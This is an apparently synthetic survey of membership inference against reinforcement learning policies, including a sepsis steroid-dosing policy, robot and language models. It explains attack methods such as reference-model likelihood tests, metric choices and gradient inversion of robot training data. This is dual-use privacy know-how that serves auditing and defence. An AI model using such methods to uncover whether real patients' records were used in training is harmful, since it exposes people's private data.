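# Membership inference against reinforcement learning policies whose weights the attacker can read

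## Policies, training data and the membership test

Membership inference means using a trained machine-learning model to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's treatment history or a demonstration recorded for a robot, was in its training data. The idea began with "tracing" attacks on medical datasets, according to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). Researchers then applied it to machine-learning models, mostly classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories. Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy, which chooses one action after another. Later, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first membership inference attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their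 attacker sees only the agent's behaviour. An attacker who has the policy's weights, the numbers set by training, can do everything that an onlooker can and also inspect the network itself. Few researchers have attacked the weights of such a policy directly, so how much the inspection adds is still largely open.

### A treatment policy and its records

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a policy that recommends a daily steroid dose for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their main data came from the de-identified records of 3,070 adults in intensive care, held in the MIMIC-IV research database. The study contains an example of nearly every basic term in the field.

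The *state* is the information available at the moment of decision, here 17 features of the patient over 24 hours, such as age, heart rate, blood glucose and a score for organ failure. The *action* is one of ten dose bands, running from zero to 400 mg in steps of 50, with a last band for anything higher. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome: +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

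$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 in this study) makes later rewards count slightly less.

One day of treatment gives one *transition*: the state, the dose, the reward and the next day's state. All the transitions from one stay, up to seven days here, form a *trajectory*.

Since the reward for survival arrives only at the end, the dose on day two has no score of its own. A *critic* is a network $Q(s,a)$ that provides one by estimating the future reward of giving dose $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, a common way to train the critic, shrinks the Bellman error, which is the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Here $r$ is the reward just received, and the max term is the best estimate for the next state $s'$. In actor-critic methods, the critic helps to train a separate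 policy network, the actor, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The owner of such a system can publish the actor and keep the critic private. Zhang and colleagues had no separate actor. Their policy picks the dose with the highest $Q$, so publishing its weights would also publish the critic.

Many methods store their transitions in a *replay buffer*. Gomrokchi (2021), in *On Privacy for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describes how the buffer splits each trajectory into single transitions, from which training draws small shuffled batches. A batch may therefore contain the second day of one patient's stay and the fifth day of another's.

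Training methods also differ in where the transitions come from. In *on-policy* training, each version of the policy collects fresh data for its own update. *Off-policy* training can also learn from data that some other policy produced, including earlier versions of the same policy and, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, human experts. *Offline* training is the extreme case of off-policy training, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never collects more. Medical policies mostly have to be trained offline. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* explains that researchers on treatment policies rely on historical data for safety and ethical reasons.

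The membership question is clearest in offline reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues call the fixed dataset the policy's "training set", the same term used for classifiers, and Gomrokchi argues that off-policy methods are the natural target because the private data exist before training starts. Purely on-policy training generates its own records, and often none of them contain a real person's data. Language models are a mixed case because the model generates its own answers during reinforcement learning, but the questions usually come from a fixed list, and a question on that list can be a member.

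### The membership game

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks, set out membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Applied to the sepsis policy, one version runs like this:

1. The challenger draws all the training records but one from the patient population.
2. The challenger draws two more records from the same population, a candidate and a substitute.
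3. A fair coin decides which of the two joins the training data.
4. The challenger trains the policy.
5. The attacker receives the policy and the candidate, and guesses how the coin fell.

The substitute keeps the dataset the same size either way. Random guessing is correct half the time, so Salem and colleagues measure the attacker's *advantage* as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. An advantage of zero means the attacker does no better than chance, and one means every guess is correct.

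The membership game has several variants. The attacker may get the weights, as here, or only answers to queries. The candidate may be a single transition or a whole trajectory, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats as separate tests for robot models. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) distinguishes a game about the average record from games about one fixed record or the worst case. That distinction matters for patients because an attack can do poorly on the average record and still detect someone with an unusual course of illness. Differential privacy, the main formal defence, applies even in a harsher game where the attacker chooses the records.

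Step 2 is easy to get wrong in an experiment. If members and non-members come from different populations, an attacker can tell them apart without examining the model. In the sepsis study, for example, Zhang and colleagues checked their policy on a second cohort of 372 patients from another database, whose median organ-failure score was 9, compared with 6 in the MIMIC-IV cohort. Someone who used those 372 patients as the non-members could report a fairly successful attack that relied on little more than the organ-failure score. The part of the MIMIC-IV cohort that Zhang and colleagues held out for validation would make a much fairer comparison.

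### Why members stand out

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error, on the training records, so the loss on those records tends to be lower than on new records from the same population. The simplest attack sets one threshold and labels every record with a loss below it a member. It works best on models that overfit, meaning they have learned the quirks of their training records along with the general pattern.

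A low loss can be badly misleading as evidence of membership, because any competent model has a low loss on easy pictures, whether or not they were in its training data. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and attacked it with a loss threshold, which labels a picture a member if the classifier's loss on it is low enough. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

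Reference models correct for this. The attacker trains or obtains them to learn how models respond to a given record when they have trained on it and when they have not. Those trained to imitate the target are often called shadow models. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half with the candidate and half without. The attacker records the probability $p$ that each model gives to the candidate's correct label, rescaled as $\log(p/(1-p))$ so that the values roughly follow a bell curve. This yields one curve for members and one for non-members, and the attacker checks which makes the target model's value more likely. For an easy picture the two curves nearly coincide, so its low loss no longer counts as evidence. With 256 reference models, LiRA found 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members while wrongly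 flagging 0.1% of non-members, compared with 0.0% for the plain loss threshold at the same error rate.

The same comparison works with models that produce sequences. *Leaky Students* (2026), an attack on language models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own text, uses only reference models trained without the candidate. At each token, it subtracts the highest log-probability among the reference models from the target's, then averages the differences, giving negative ones less weight. The main drawback of reference models is the computation they require. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that the leading attacks use hundreds of shadow models, and that a few models trained to copy the target closely give better results with under 5% of the computation. For a small policy such as the sepsis one, whose network has two hidden layers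 of 256 units, computing time would hardly be an obstacle. The attacker would more likely run short of comparable patient records.

It is unclear how far this carries over to policies. Unlike a classifier, a policy has no correct label to fit, and offline training tries to do better than the recorded decisions, so the policy may well learn to avoid the dose that a member received. The policy of Zhang and colleagues would have given steroids on the first day to 55% of the MIMIC-IV patients, whereas the clinicians gave them to 63%. An attacker therefore needs another measure of fit, perhaps the Bellman error on the recorded transition. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with conservative Q-learning, which favours the doses in the records and penalises doses that the data do not support. This should leave some trace of the training data, but that is inferred from the method and they did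 not test it. There is more evidence for language models. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning left a signal through "policy collapse", meaning that the model's reasoning became more stable and less varied on questions from the training set.

### Scoring an attack

Most attacks give each candidate a score and call it a member if the score exceeds a threshold the attacker chooses. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. *Accuracy*, in this literature, usually means the share of correct guesses on an even mix of members and non-members. The *AUC* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member, as *DIME* (2026) explains for attacks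 on image generators. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. *TPR at a fixed FPR* is the share of members flagged when the threshold is strict enough that only, say, 0.1% of non-members are flagged.

Carlini and colleagues object to accuracy and AUC because both are averages. They compare a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously harms anyone.

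Averages also don't account for how rare members are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. An attack with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 90 members and 990 non-members, so only about 8% of the candidates it flags are members. An attack with a TPR of 8% and an FPR of 0.1% flags 8 members and about 10 non-members, so about 45% of the candidates it flags are members. On an even mix of members and non-members, the first attack has an accuracy of 90% and the second only 54%, but when members are this rare, a candidate flagged by the second is far more likely to be a member.

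The share of accusations that are true is the attack's *precision*. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use the formula

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where $p$ is the share of members among the candidates. What drives it is the ratio of TPR to FPR. Being flagged multiplies the odds of membership by that ratio, which is 9 for the first attack and 80 for the second.

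| Members among candidates | Precision at 90% TPR, 10% FPR | Precision at 8% TPR, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |

Even 45% is a poor basis for accusing anyone. An attack that finds 8% of members would reach 95% in the last row only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one non-member in 23,500.

Jebreel and colleagues apply that 95% threshold, with members at 10% of candidates, and find that 16 of 61 published combinations of attack and dataset meet it. Some of the other 45 failed only because the original papers left out the necessary figures, so the count is somewhat strict. It also covers only classifiers, and only attacks that do not use the weights. Attacks can perform worse in practice than the published rates suggest, because a real attacker does not know the members and must set the threshold on reference models instead of the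 target. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) re-tested LiRA that way, on models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. The real false-positive rate differed from the intended one, and precision often dropped well below its near-perfect published level. The flagged records also changed considerably between training runs, though the ranking of records by risk was more stable.

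Someone who wants to clean a dataset or enforce a copyright may care more about not missing members than about keeping the FPR low. For such uses, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes measuring the share of non-members ruled out when almost no members are missed. The 90% attack above would be the better first filter here, because it rules out 8,910 of the 9,900 non-members and misses ten members.

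### What a correct guess reveals

Membership can be sensitive in itself. Salem and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease, where proving that someone is a member reveals that they had the infection. The sepsis study by Zhang and colleagues included only patients who had sepsis, spent time in intensive care and received steroids, so membership implies all three. But an attacker who can run the test on a full trajectory already has the daily doses and organ-failure scores, and learns little about the illness from the result. Jebreel and colleagues argue more generally that a membership attack threatens privacy only if it adds to what an attacker could plausibly know beforehand, and they conclude that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. That seems right for many attempts to discover a diagnosis, but less so when the secret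 is where the record came from, such as an addiction clinic.

The objection is much weaker when the person running the test holds the record legitimately. A hospital may suspect that a company trained on its patients' trajectories, or a robotics firm may find a competitor's policy suspiciously familiar. Both already have the records and want to know only whether the model was trained on them.

Regulators are also interested in this test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, wrote in its Opinion 28/2024 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that inferring membership from a model may be possible in realistic scenarios. A developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous, and so outside data-protection law, needs evidence that nobody can obtain personal data from it by reasonable means. Webinar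 slides from the EDPB's secretariat (2025) list resistance to membership inference among the things to test. The developer knows which records are members and can measure the test's error rates directly, while an outside hospital has to estimate them from reference models. The hospital also needs a very low false-positive rate for its accusation to be credible.

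## What counts as a member of a policy's training data

The records behind a policy come in layers. In hospital data, a day of treatment belongs to a stay, and one patient may have several stays. A language model may train on a question for which nobody recorded an answer. Whether "this record" was in the training data can depend on the layer, so an attacker has to choose a unit first. Researchers have used these:

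| Unit | What the record contains | What a positive finding reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | One step, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ | One decision was in the data, such as a patient's dose on one day |
| Trajectory | All the transitions of one episode | A particular hospital stay or robot demonstration was in the data |
| Collection | Several trajectories from one person or source | That person was a patient, user or demonstrator, or the developer used that owner's data |
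| Prompt | A question or task $x$, with no answer from the model | The question was on the training list |
| Preference triple | A prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ | Someone's ranking of those two answers was in the data |

### Steps, episodes and people

A single transition rarely reveals much about a patient, because many patients with similar readings get the same dose. A trajectory identifies a patient far better, since a week of heart rates, glucose levels and doses is unlikely to match anyone else's. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* tests robot policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a movement. It gives household routines and episodes of patient care as examples of what a demonstration could expose. The transitions in these policies' training data have no reward, because the policies learn by copying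 demonstrations.

Anyone who offers a privacy guarantee has to define in advance the unit it protects. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the outcome of training, so the strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. In offline reinforcement learning, a record is usually a trajectory. *Privacy Preserving Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) specified an individual's full trajectory, "not merely one transition", and *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) also counts a trajectory as one data point. *PrivORL* (2025), a method for producing synthetic training data, allows the record to be either a transition or a trajectory.

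Protecting a single trajectory gives a person the same protection only if that person contributed just one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy* (2022) explicitly assumes that each user is one trajectory. But a patient with five hospital stays may contribute five, in which case an epsilon of 1 per stay becomes 5 for the patient. Ignoring the small delta term, the patient's data could then multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $e^5 \approx 148$, rather than $e^1 \approx 2.7$.

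The doses in a patient's record are a clinician's decisions, so the record also contains data about the clinician, and one clinician treats many patients. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) protects the decision-maker, and so treats everything one expert contributed as a single record. Gomrokchi and colleagues likewise separate attacks on one trajectory from attacks on a collection that represents a user. In their example, a chatbot trains on its conversations, and an attacker can establish that a user's data was included only by correctly identifying a batch of that user's exchanges. For an owner such as a hospital, the collection is usually the natural unit too, because the hospital cares much more about whether someone used its data than about which stay they used.

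### Prompts and preferences

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to each question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The model's answers change from round to round as it trains, and only the question and its reference answer come from outside. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) therefore defines a record as a question together with its reference answer, and its privacy guarantee covers every answer the model wrote to that question. The paper's examples of confidential prompts include exam items, cases with adjudicated outcomes and support tickets. Zhao and colleagues warn that the unit is "a prompt, not a person", so the guarantee weakens as one person contributes more prompts. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement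 Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt alone as the candidate whose membership is tested.

A worked reference solution, if one exists, is not part of either record. As *From Representation to Readout* points out, the reward does not depend on its text, so RLVR never fits the model to it directly. An attacker who measures how well the model predicts that solution is therefore measuring something that training is unlikely to have changed much.

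*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks on a prompt with one answer from attacks on a whole preference triple, which consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The distinction matters when both answers are already public and only the ranking is private.

Whether the policy trains on the preference triples (a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer) depends on the algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the triples themselves. The older method trains a separate reward model on them, then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the policy against the reward model's scores. Feng and colleagues attacked the language model Mistral-7B after it was trained with rankings from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Under DPO, the attack on whole triples reached an AUC of 0.93, compared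 with 0.80 for the preferred answer alone. Under PPO, the attack on triples reached only 0.52. The gap between DPO and PPO was much smaller on film reviews, where the DPO figure was 0.56. The PPO results cover only the policy, and a developer who also released the reward model would be publishing the network that trained on the triples.

### Partial, unused and near-duplicate records

Sometimes only part of a trajectory goes into training, for example because the developer dropped days with missing readings. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* counts a trajectory as a member if the share of its steps used in training is at least a threshold $\rho$. If training used four days of a seven-day hospital stay, the share is 0.57, so the stay is a member at $\rho = 0.5$ but not at $\rho = 1$. The choice of $\rho$ is a convention, and it made no difference in the paper's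 own experiments, which used either all of a demonstration for training or none of it. For a patient, the use of even one day is an exposure, which favours the lowest possible threshold. An owner who alleges wholesale copying might reasonably set a higher one.

Shuffling the steps in a replay buffer doesn't change which records are members, because every day of the stay is still in the buffer. The policy also seems to retain information about the order of the steps. When Gomrokchi and colleagues trained their attack on trajectories assembled from randomly drawn steps, its accuracy fell considerably, even though the target policy had learned from shuffled steps.

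A different problem is that random sampling may leave some members unused in training. In the main experiment of Zhao and colleagues on competition mathematics, each of 6,988 problems had about a 1.8% chance of selection in each of 50 rounds, so training never used about 40% of them. These unused problems are members by definition, but no attack on the weights can tell them from non-members better than chance. The same can happen with a replay buffer. Training misses about 37% of transitions if it draws each one once on average, but fewer than 1% if it draws each one five times on average.

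Even a prompt used in training may have almost no effect on the policy's weights. Common RLVR algorithms score each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong gives almost no training signal. Liu and colleagues note that one such algorithm, DAPO, discards these prompts. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a prompt was not on the list of training prompts.

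Near-duplicates cause a problem because the definitions require an exact match. Two consecutive days of a stable patient's stay can be almost identical. If only one is in the training data, the other is formally a non-member, but the policy may well treat both alike. An attack that flags the non-member day is wrong by the definition, but it has correctly detected that the patient's data was used in training. Splitting the data by patient avoids this problem because both days then fall on the same side of the split.

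### Environments and training settings

Some policies collect all their own experience, often in a simulator. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, considered membership inference on a single data point "not applicable" to such policies, and tried instead to infer the environment in which a policy had trained. "Not applicable" is slightly too strong if the episodes begin from a private list of starting states, since a starting state can be a member in the same way as a prompt.

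In one experiment, the target was an agent that had learned to reach a fixed goal on a 7-by-7 floor plan, sensing only distances in eight directions. The attacker knew the rules and the reward and could query the agent, but could not read its weights. A search program proposed floor plans, trained an agent on each, and kept the plans whose agents behaved most like the target. It then recombined and altered those plans and repeated the process. The recovered plans were right on 95.83% of cells for agents that gave action probabilities, and on 89.55% for agents that gave only their chosen action. Random search reached 69% and 61%, so much of each plan was easy to guess.

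Pan and colleagues also trained shadow policies under five to nine candidate settings, such as a heavier robot torso or a more slippery road. They identified the target policy's training setting 81% to 94% of the time by comparing how the policies performed across all the candidates.

Recovering a building's floor plan from a policy's weights can be a serious leak, but it is not membership inference. Every trajectory recorded in the building shares that floor plan, so one recorded the day after training ended would fit the recovered plan as well as a member does.

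Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, not members of the training data. *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) infers them from a policy's behaviour, with over 90% accuracy in some cases, including a policy trained with PPO to balance a pole. Knowing the hyperparameters doesn't identify anyone in the data, but it could help an attacker build shadow models that match the policy more closely.

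### Choosing the non-members

Researchers can mistake leakage about the environment for leakage about membership, as they could with the organ-failure score in the two sepsis cohorts. If all the members are demonstrations from one building and the non-members come from elsewhere, an attack that detects the building will appear very accurate, but it would also flag demonstrations from that building that the developer never used.

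The policy that collected the data, the collection period and even the random seed can cause the same confusion. Offline training often keeps a policy close to the behaviour in its data, so the trained policy behaves similarly to the one that collected the data. Gomrokchi and colleagues used a training method of this kind. They trained their attack to predict whether a recorded trajectory and one produced by a policy belonged to the same trained model. If the non-members in such a test come from a collecting policy with a different seed, some of the attack's accuracy may come from recognising the collecting policy.

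Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. Let $Y(1)$ be the attack's score for a record if the developer trains on it, and $Y(0)$ the score if the developer does not. The quantity to measure is the average effect of inclusion,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

over the population of interest. A given model shows only one of the two scores for each record, just as a patient in a drug trial either gets the drug or does not.

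The cleanest solution is a randomised trial that flips a coin to include or exclude a record and trains a new model each time. Flipping coins for many records and training only one model takes much less computation, but then each record can affect the scores of the others. Even and colleagues show that the resulting error is small for loss-based attacks if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one record barely changes the losses. It is unclear how well this holds in reinforcement learning. A critic's target for one day of treatment includes its estimate for the next day, so transitions from the same hospital stay probably affect one another quite strongly. Flipping one coin per patient would at least include or exclude those transitions together.

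An outside auditor usually can't randomise membership, because the model is already trained. The auditor has some known members and some known non-members, and the two groups may differ. To correct for this, Even and colleagues train a classifier that uses only the records, not the model, to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that record $x$ is a member. They then weight each non-member by $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$ so that the weighted non-members resemble the members. A non-member with an estimated probability of 80% gets a weight of 4, and one with 20% gets 0.25.

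They checked the correction against fair comparisons, in which the non-members came from the same source as the members:

| Test | AUC, mismatched non-members | AUC after correction | AUC, fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with mostly clean members and mostly noisy non-members | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Language model, with press-statement titles from two US administrations | Above 0.95 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

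In the language-model test, most of the apparent success came from telling the administrations apart. Cleaning the data can create a similar bias. If a developer removes everything that resembles a training record from the held-out set, the filtering itself makes the remaining non-members unusual. Even and colleagues examined six text collections with this bias, and for several of them, including GitHub and PubMed Central, correcting for it removed most of the signal.

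The correction works only where the groups overlap. If one hospital always gave more than 200 mg and another never did, the classifier would separate their records perfectly, and no weighting could make one hospital's records representative of the other's. The method has so far been tested on regression, image classification and language modelling, but not on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

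It is therefore much better to set non-members aside at random before training, splitting by patient or whatever unit the attack concerns, and to draw them from the same collectors, seeds and period as the members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* comes close to this by splitting each set of demonstrations in half. Liu and colleagues take both members and non-members from the test portion of one mathematics benchmark, which also reduces the risk that the problems were in the model's earlier training data.

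A useful check is to run the attack on the model before the training in question. In the robot study, an attack based on errors in the predicted action had an AUC of 0.505 before fine-tuning, so the two halves had no obvious difference that it could exploit. *From Representation to Readout* made a similar comparison with 64 member and 64 non-member questions. The model's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher on the members before RLVR and 8.2 points higher afterwards, but with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the later gap was wide, from 0.8 to 15.9 points.

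Small samples are more of a problem with larger units of membership. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* tested 10,000 transitions each from members and non-members, but only 100 trajectories from each. It reports true-positive rates for trajectories at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although a single false positive among 100 non-members is already a rate of 1%. Even with no false positives in the sample, the underlying rate could be as high as about 3%.

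## What the attacker can see, from actions to weights

An attacker with a patient's record and a fair set of non-members still needs something to measure. One attacker may see only the dose that a policy recommends, while another holds the whole network and can work out how each weight would respond to that record. The main levels of access are these:

| Access | What the attacker can compute | Who is likely to have it |
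|---|---|---|
| Actions only | How far the policy's action is from the recorded one, or how smoothly it behaves | Users of a service, onlookers, most outside evaluators |
| Action or token probabilities | How likely the policy is to take the recorded action | Users of an interface that returns probabilities, some auditors |
| Architecture without weights | Reference models built like the target | Readers of a paper or technical documentation |
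| The actor's weights | Exact probabilities at any state, activations, gradients | Downloaders of open weights, thieves, insiders, some buyers of robots |
| Actor and critic | Value estimates and Bellman errors as well | Insiders, thieves, downloaders of a released Q-network |
| Pre-RL or intermediate checkpoints | How any of these quantities changed during training | Downloaders of a public base model, insiders |
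| Gradients observed during training | Approximate copies of the training records | The operator of a shared training server, or someone who intercepts its traffic |

An attacker's access can mix these levels. For example, they may know the architecture but see only actions, or have the public base model but only limited access to the version trained from it.

### Actions and probabilities

An attacker who sees only actions can have one of two kinds of access. In the attack by Gomrokchi and colleagues, the attacker sees trajectories that the trained policy produces as it acts in its environment. The action-only attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* instead feed the model the camera image and instruction from the candidate record and examine the movement it outputs. A passer-by watching a warehouse robot could not do that, but the robot's owner perhaps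 could, by substituting recorded images for the camera feed.

The attacks also differ in how much of the candidate record the attacker must already have. Measuring the error in the robot's movement requires the recorded movement. The same paper's smoothness tests need only the images and the instruction, so an attacker with a demonstration's camera footage and instruction but not its motor commands could still run them.

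An attacker who sees the policy's action probabilities needs far fewer queries than one who sees only the chosen actions. Suppose a policy chooses its actions at random and gives the recorded action a 1% chance. An attacker who sees only the chosen actions would have to submit the same state about 10,000 times to estimate that probability to within a tenth of its value, while an interface that returns probabilities gives it in one query. Some policies are deterministic and have no such probabilities to reveal. The sepsis policy is one of them, and it returns the same dose every time a query is repeated.

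Outside evaluators of advanced AI models mostly see only outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that let an evaluator use some internal signals while the developer keeps the parameters. The developer can then record what the evaluator does, which is impossible after a download. Charnock and colleagues also warn that log-probabilities can expose details of a model's size and architecture, so a developer who offers them may reveal somewhat more than intended.

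### Knowing only the architecture

Like the hyperparameters, a description of the network mainly helps an attacker build reference models that resemble the target, and does not identify anyone in the training data.

The imitative attack of Du and colleagues shows how useful this resemblance is. The attacker first trains a new model on separate data to reproduce the target's output probabilities. This copy approximates how the target treats non-members. The attacker then trains the copy further on selected records, using the true labels, to learn how the outputs shift once a record becomes a member. Ten pairs of models, each consisting of a copy before and after this further training, were enough for the main experiments.

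On CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 3.42% of members. When Du and colleagues replaced the imitations with ordinary shadow models, which learn nothing from the target, it found 1.46%. When the imitations could copy only the target's chosen labels, it found 2.03%. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the target's full outputs. Imitations with the wrong architecture performed only slightly worse, but those trained on data from a different source performed noticeably worse.

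These tests used classifiers. An attacker could similarly imitate a policy by matching its action probabilities over many states, but the result may not hold for policies. If it does, hiding the architecture of a treatment policy would do very little to protect patients.

### What the weights give at once

Someone who downloads a policy can run it on any state they can write down, without a simulator, robot or patient. For the sepsis policy, they would enter the 17 features from a recorded day and read the network's output. Because they run the policy privately, the developer cannot limit the number of queries or notice a suspicious pattern in them.

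The weights also give exact action probabilities. Many policies for continuous actions, such as the force applied to a robot's joint, output the mean $\mu(s)$ and spread $\sigma(s)$ of a bell curve and then draw an action from it. For a single recorded action $a$, the attacker can calculate

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma(s)^2} - \log \sigma(s) + \text{constant}.$$

An attacker who can observe only the policy's actions has only samples from its action distribution. Training on a state might affect the spread of that distribution, for instance by making the policy unusually certain in that state, but the attacker would need many samples from the same state to detect this.

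A permissive enough query interface could in principle return everything described so far, but it normally wouldn't return gradients or activations. Activations are the intermediate values inside the network as it processes a state. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ shows how a small change to each weight in $\theta$ would affect the probability of the recorded action. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker all of this for image classifiers, and the same calculations work on a neural-network policy. The paper suggests that insiders, outside auditors and people with debugging or evaluation interfaces could have such access. Its attacker also needs extra data from the same population as the training records, because the weights don't supply non-members for comparison.

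Finally, the attacker can skip any processing the developer applies to the network's outputs, such as rounding recommended doses, adding random noise to them, or paraphrasing a language model's answers. These steps run in the developer's own software, so someone with the weights can run the network without them. The attacker can't skip noise added during training in the same way, because it has already affected the weights.

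What else an attacker can see depends on how they got the weights. A robot that runs its policy on board stores the weights, so a determined buyer may be able to extract them. If the policy runs on the vendor's server, the buyer sees only actions. A thief or insider may get much more than someone who downloads the weights, including the critic and old checkpoints. If they also get the replay buffer, they can look up the record and don't need membership inference. An auditor's access is usually somewhere in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors with this kind of access can typically view the weights, training procedure and source code, but not the training data.

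### The critic and earlier checkpoints

An actor alone gives an incomplete picture of how training would treat a record. In a basic policy-gradient method, the update for one step is proportional to

$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The actor's weights give the attacker the gradient but not the advantage. The attacker therefore can't tell how strongly training would push on the recorded action, or even whether it would make that action more or less likely. A critic helps to estimate the advantage. It also lets the attacker calculate the Bellman error on a recorded transition.

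A developer can withhold this by keeping the critic private, except in a system like the sepsis policy, where the critic is the policy. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, has no critic. Liu and colleagues explain that it samples several answers to a question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Anyone with the weights and a way to check answers can repeat this calculation, but only for the finished model, and the advantages during training may have been quite different.

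A pre-RL checkpoint gives the attacker a baseline. If a language model could already solve a question before reinforcement learning, its success afterwards is poor evidence that the question was in the training data. An attacker with both sets of weights can compare the two models on the same question and consider only what changed. Liu and colleagues assume that their auditor has the exact base model or a close equivalent. They consider this realistic because developers who release a modified model often have to disclose which family it came from, and fingerprinting can often identify the base model anyway. The comparison works less well for a small policy trained from scratch, because its starting weights are random.

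Intermediate checkpoints can reveal more, depending on how far apart they are. If training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, then two consecutive sets of weights reveal the gradient between them exactly:

$$g_t = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta}.$$

From checkpoints saved thousands of steps apart, an attacker can see only the sum of the updates between them, which mixes many records together. Common optimisers complicate the attacker's calculation further because each update also depends on earlier gradients.

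### Gradients leaked during training

Federated learning exposes individual gradients by design. Hospitals or robots keep their data and send only the gradients they calculate from it to a central server, which updates a shared model. An attacker at the server can try to find the data that would produce a given gradient. This is a more serious exposure than membership inference because the attacker doesn't need a candidate record to test.

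Li, Ding and Zhao (2023), in *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, attacked gradients from robots in simulated homes. One of the two models they attacked was a deep Q-network, which outputs a value for every action. Only the value of the action the robot took enters the loss, so when a gradient comes from a single step, the part for the last layer's bias terms has just one non-zero entry, and its position identifies the action. The attacker then starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same gradient as the robot's camera images. The size of the original gradient helps to recover the target value.

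The attack identified the action correctly in all 240 samples. The reconstructed colour images of rooms were noisy but often recognisable, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is identical. The average error in the target value was below 1.1%. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because each gradient came from one sample and a newly initialised network, and the attacker knew the architecture, weights and training objective.

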